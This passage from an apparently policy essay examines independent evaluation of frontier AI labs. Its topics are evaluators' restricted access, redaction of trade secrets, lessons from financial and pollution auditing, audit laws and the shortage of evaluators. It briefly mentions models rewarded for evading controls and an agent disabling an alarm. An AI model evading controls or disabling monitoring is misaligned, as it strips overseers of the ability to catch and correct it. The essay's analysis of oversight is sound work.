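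| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments could still find important problems. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for evading controls, which outsiders could not determine from a released model. But Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of assessors, concluded that the terms did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord rather than to Altman's pledge.

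The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

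Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule stops Apollo from publishing mistakes or rumours. But if an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week, and Apollo had no access to a record of this, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Boeing's representatives faced a similar obstacle when they had to take concerns to Boeing's own unit before going to the regulator.

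### When the evidence of risk is a trade secret

Many facts about risk have little commercial value. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a company skipped a test or that an agent disabled an alarm. It is harder to disclose a risk without revealing commercial secrets when the risk comes from the company's technical success, as it does when AI speeds up AI research. Evidence of what caused the speedup could help a rival speed up its own research.

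METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded team's work, used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews. METR could freely publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

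Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up AI development, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders could not tell how much each motive had contributed to the redactions.

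The missing evidence mattered because METR and Anthropic's researchers both thought much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. For a simple fact, such as whether a company ran a test, readers can more easily rely on an evaluator who has seen the record.

Leaks are another concern. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. Still, better security at evaluators would help justify wider access.

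### Four ways to manage the conflict

Anthropic and OpenAI already use redaction with notice, which tells readers that evidence is missing and lets the evaluator explain whether the conclusions depend on it. METR went further and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, and readers who learn that a removed passage was important still cannot judge whether the company was right to remove it.

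A regulator could receive the full report in confidence and check the redactions. Someone independent could then examine the evidence even if the public could not read it. European officials already receive confidential model reports, but California gets only summaries of internal risk assessments. The public would still have to trust that officials were reading the full report, as people who live near nuclear plants have to trust the NRC and INPO.

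Companies have also discussed banning evaluators from working at two AI developers at the same time, according to Reuters. This would make it harder for someone to accidentally carry a secret to a rival. But it would also prevent the same person from comparing two companies' safeguards, which is one advantage of using outsiders. INPO includes staff from other utilities in its inspection teams for this reason. A ban on individuals would do less harm than a ban on whole organisations, because METR could still keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

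Another idea under discussion was to have company employees watch evaluators work. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but employees would probably be less candid in interviews with an observer present. Companies could reduce this problem by limiting observers to technical work and allowing private interviews.

Paying evaluators through a third party would give them one less reason to defer to a company that asks for a redaction, though it would not protect trade secrets. How much it would help depends on whether payment from a company influences its auditors.

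### Whether the payer influences the auditor

Evidence from financial auditing is mixed. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and others that they worked for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. No real fee was at stake, which suggests that auditors can favour a client without being deliberately dishonest.

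In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied audits of American companies in financial distress. They found no significant link between the fees a company paid its auditor for other services and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail. Auditors may have stayed independent because they wanted to protect their reputations and feared lawsuits from investors. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but there is no comparable history of lawsuits against them to make them careful.

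The clearest test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories were already required to have their pollution audited every year, but chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate work.

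Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate emissions, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. This more accurate reporting led factories to reduce their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Rechecking alone could have a large effect. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and an independent team rechecks one reading in five at random, the team has an 89% chance of checking at least one of the falsified readings (1 − 0.8^10). A regulator could likewise repeat a random sample of an AI evaluator's tests.

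METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR accepts access and tokens, which are credits for running companies' models. Access can work like a fee, because an evaluator that loses it can no longer do its job. METR and Redwood's concern about deterring companies from future investigations shows that evaluators can feel this pressure without being paid. A third-party fund would therefore leave much of the problem in place unless it also chose the evaluators and a rule guaranteed them access.

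### Making outside checks routine

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four measures. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how evaluations should work. A company could sign an agreement with a friendly evaluator, give that evaluator access to only one model and plausibly claim to have complied.

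Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The main advantage over the accord is that companies will not be able to avoid an audit by withdrawing consent. Regular audits may also make evaluators less worried that one critical report will end the practice. But the Gujarat audits were also annual and compulsory, and most violations went unreported while factories chose their own auditors.

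An audit law also has to define what auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Checking whether the safeguards are adequate requires a standard for adequacy, and experts have not agreed on one for many severe risks. A sensible first audit could confirm facts that do not depend on such a standard, such as which internal models exist, whether monitoring was running and whether the company reported all its test results.

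The disclosure rules in SB 53 and the European Code only reveal when a developer does not use outside evaluators. An audit requirement makes it illegal not to use them, as Governor Newsom's proposed testing requirement would in California.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six people. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum each hosted three teams of this size, they would need 108 evaluators. That is more than the entire technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2025. Developers outside the forum would need evaluators too, and a ban on working for rivals would make evaluators harder to share.

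Outside evaluation may be limited more by a shortage of experts than by money. If a fully equipped evaluator cost $500,000 a year, Anthropic's planned investment of at least $200 million a year could pay for 400. People who understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading test are harder to find, and many of them already work for the companies or have friends who do. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges argues that under accountants' independence rules METR would probably have to step aside, but applying those rules strictly would shrink an already small pool of experts.

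Evaluators are also short of time. Three researchers reading one message or file a minute, eight hours a day, could have read only about 12% of the Hugging Face agents' output in six days. METR and Redwood instead delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones.

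Some of the work needs less specialised knowledge. An experienced auditor from another industry could check whether a company kept its logs, whether alerts reached the right people and whether the company used the same version it had tested. That would leave specialists more time to look for deception in models and to check the AI agents' analysis.
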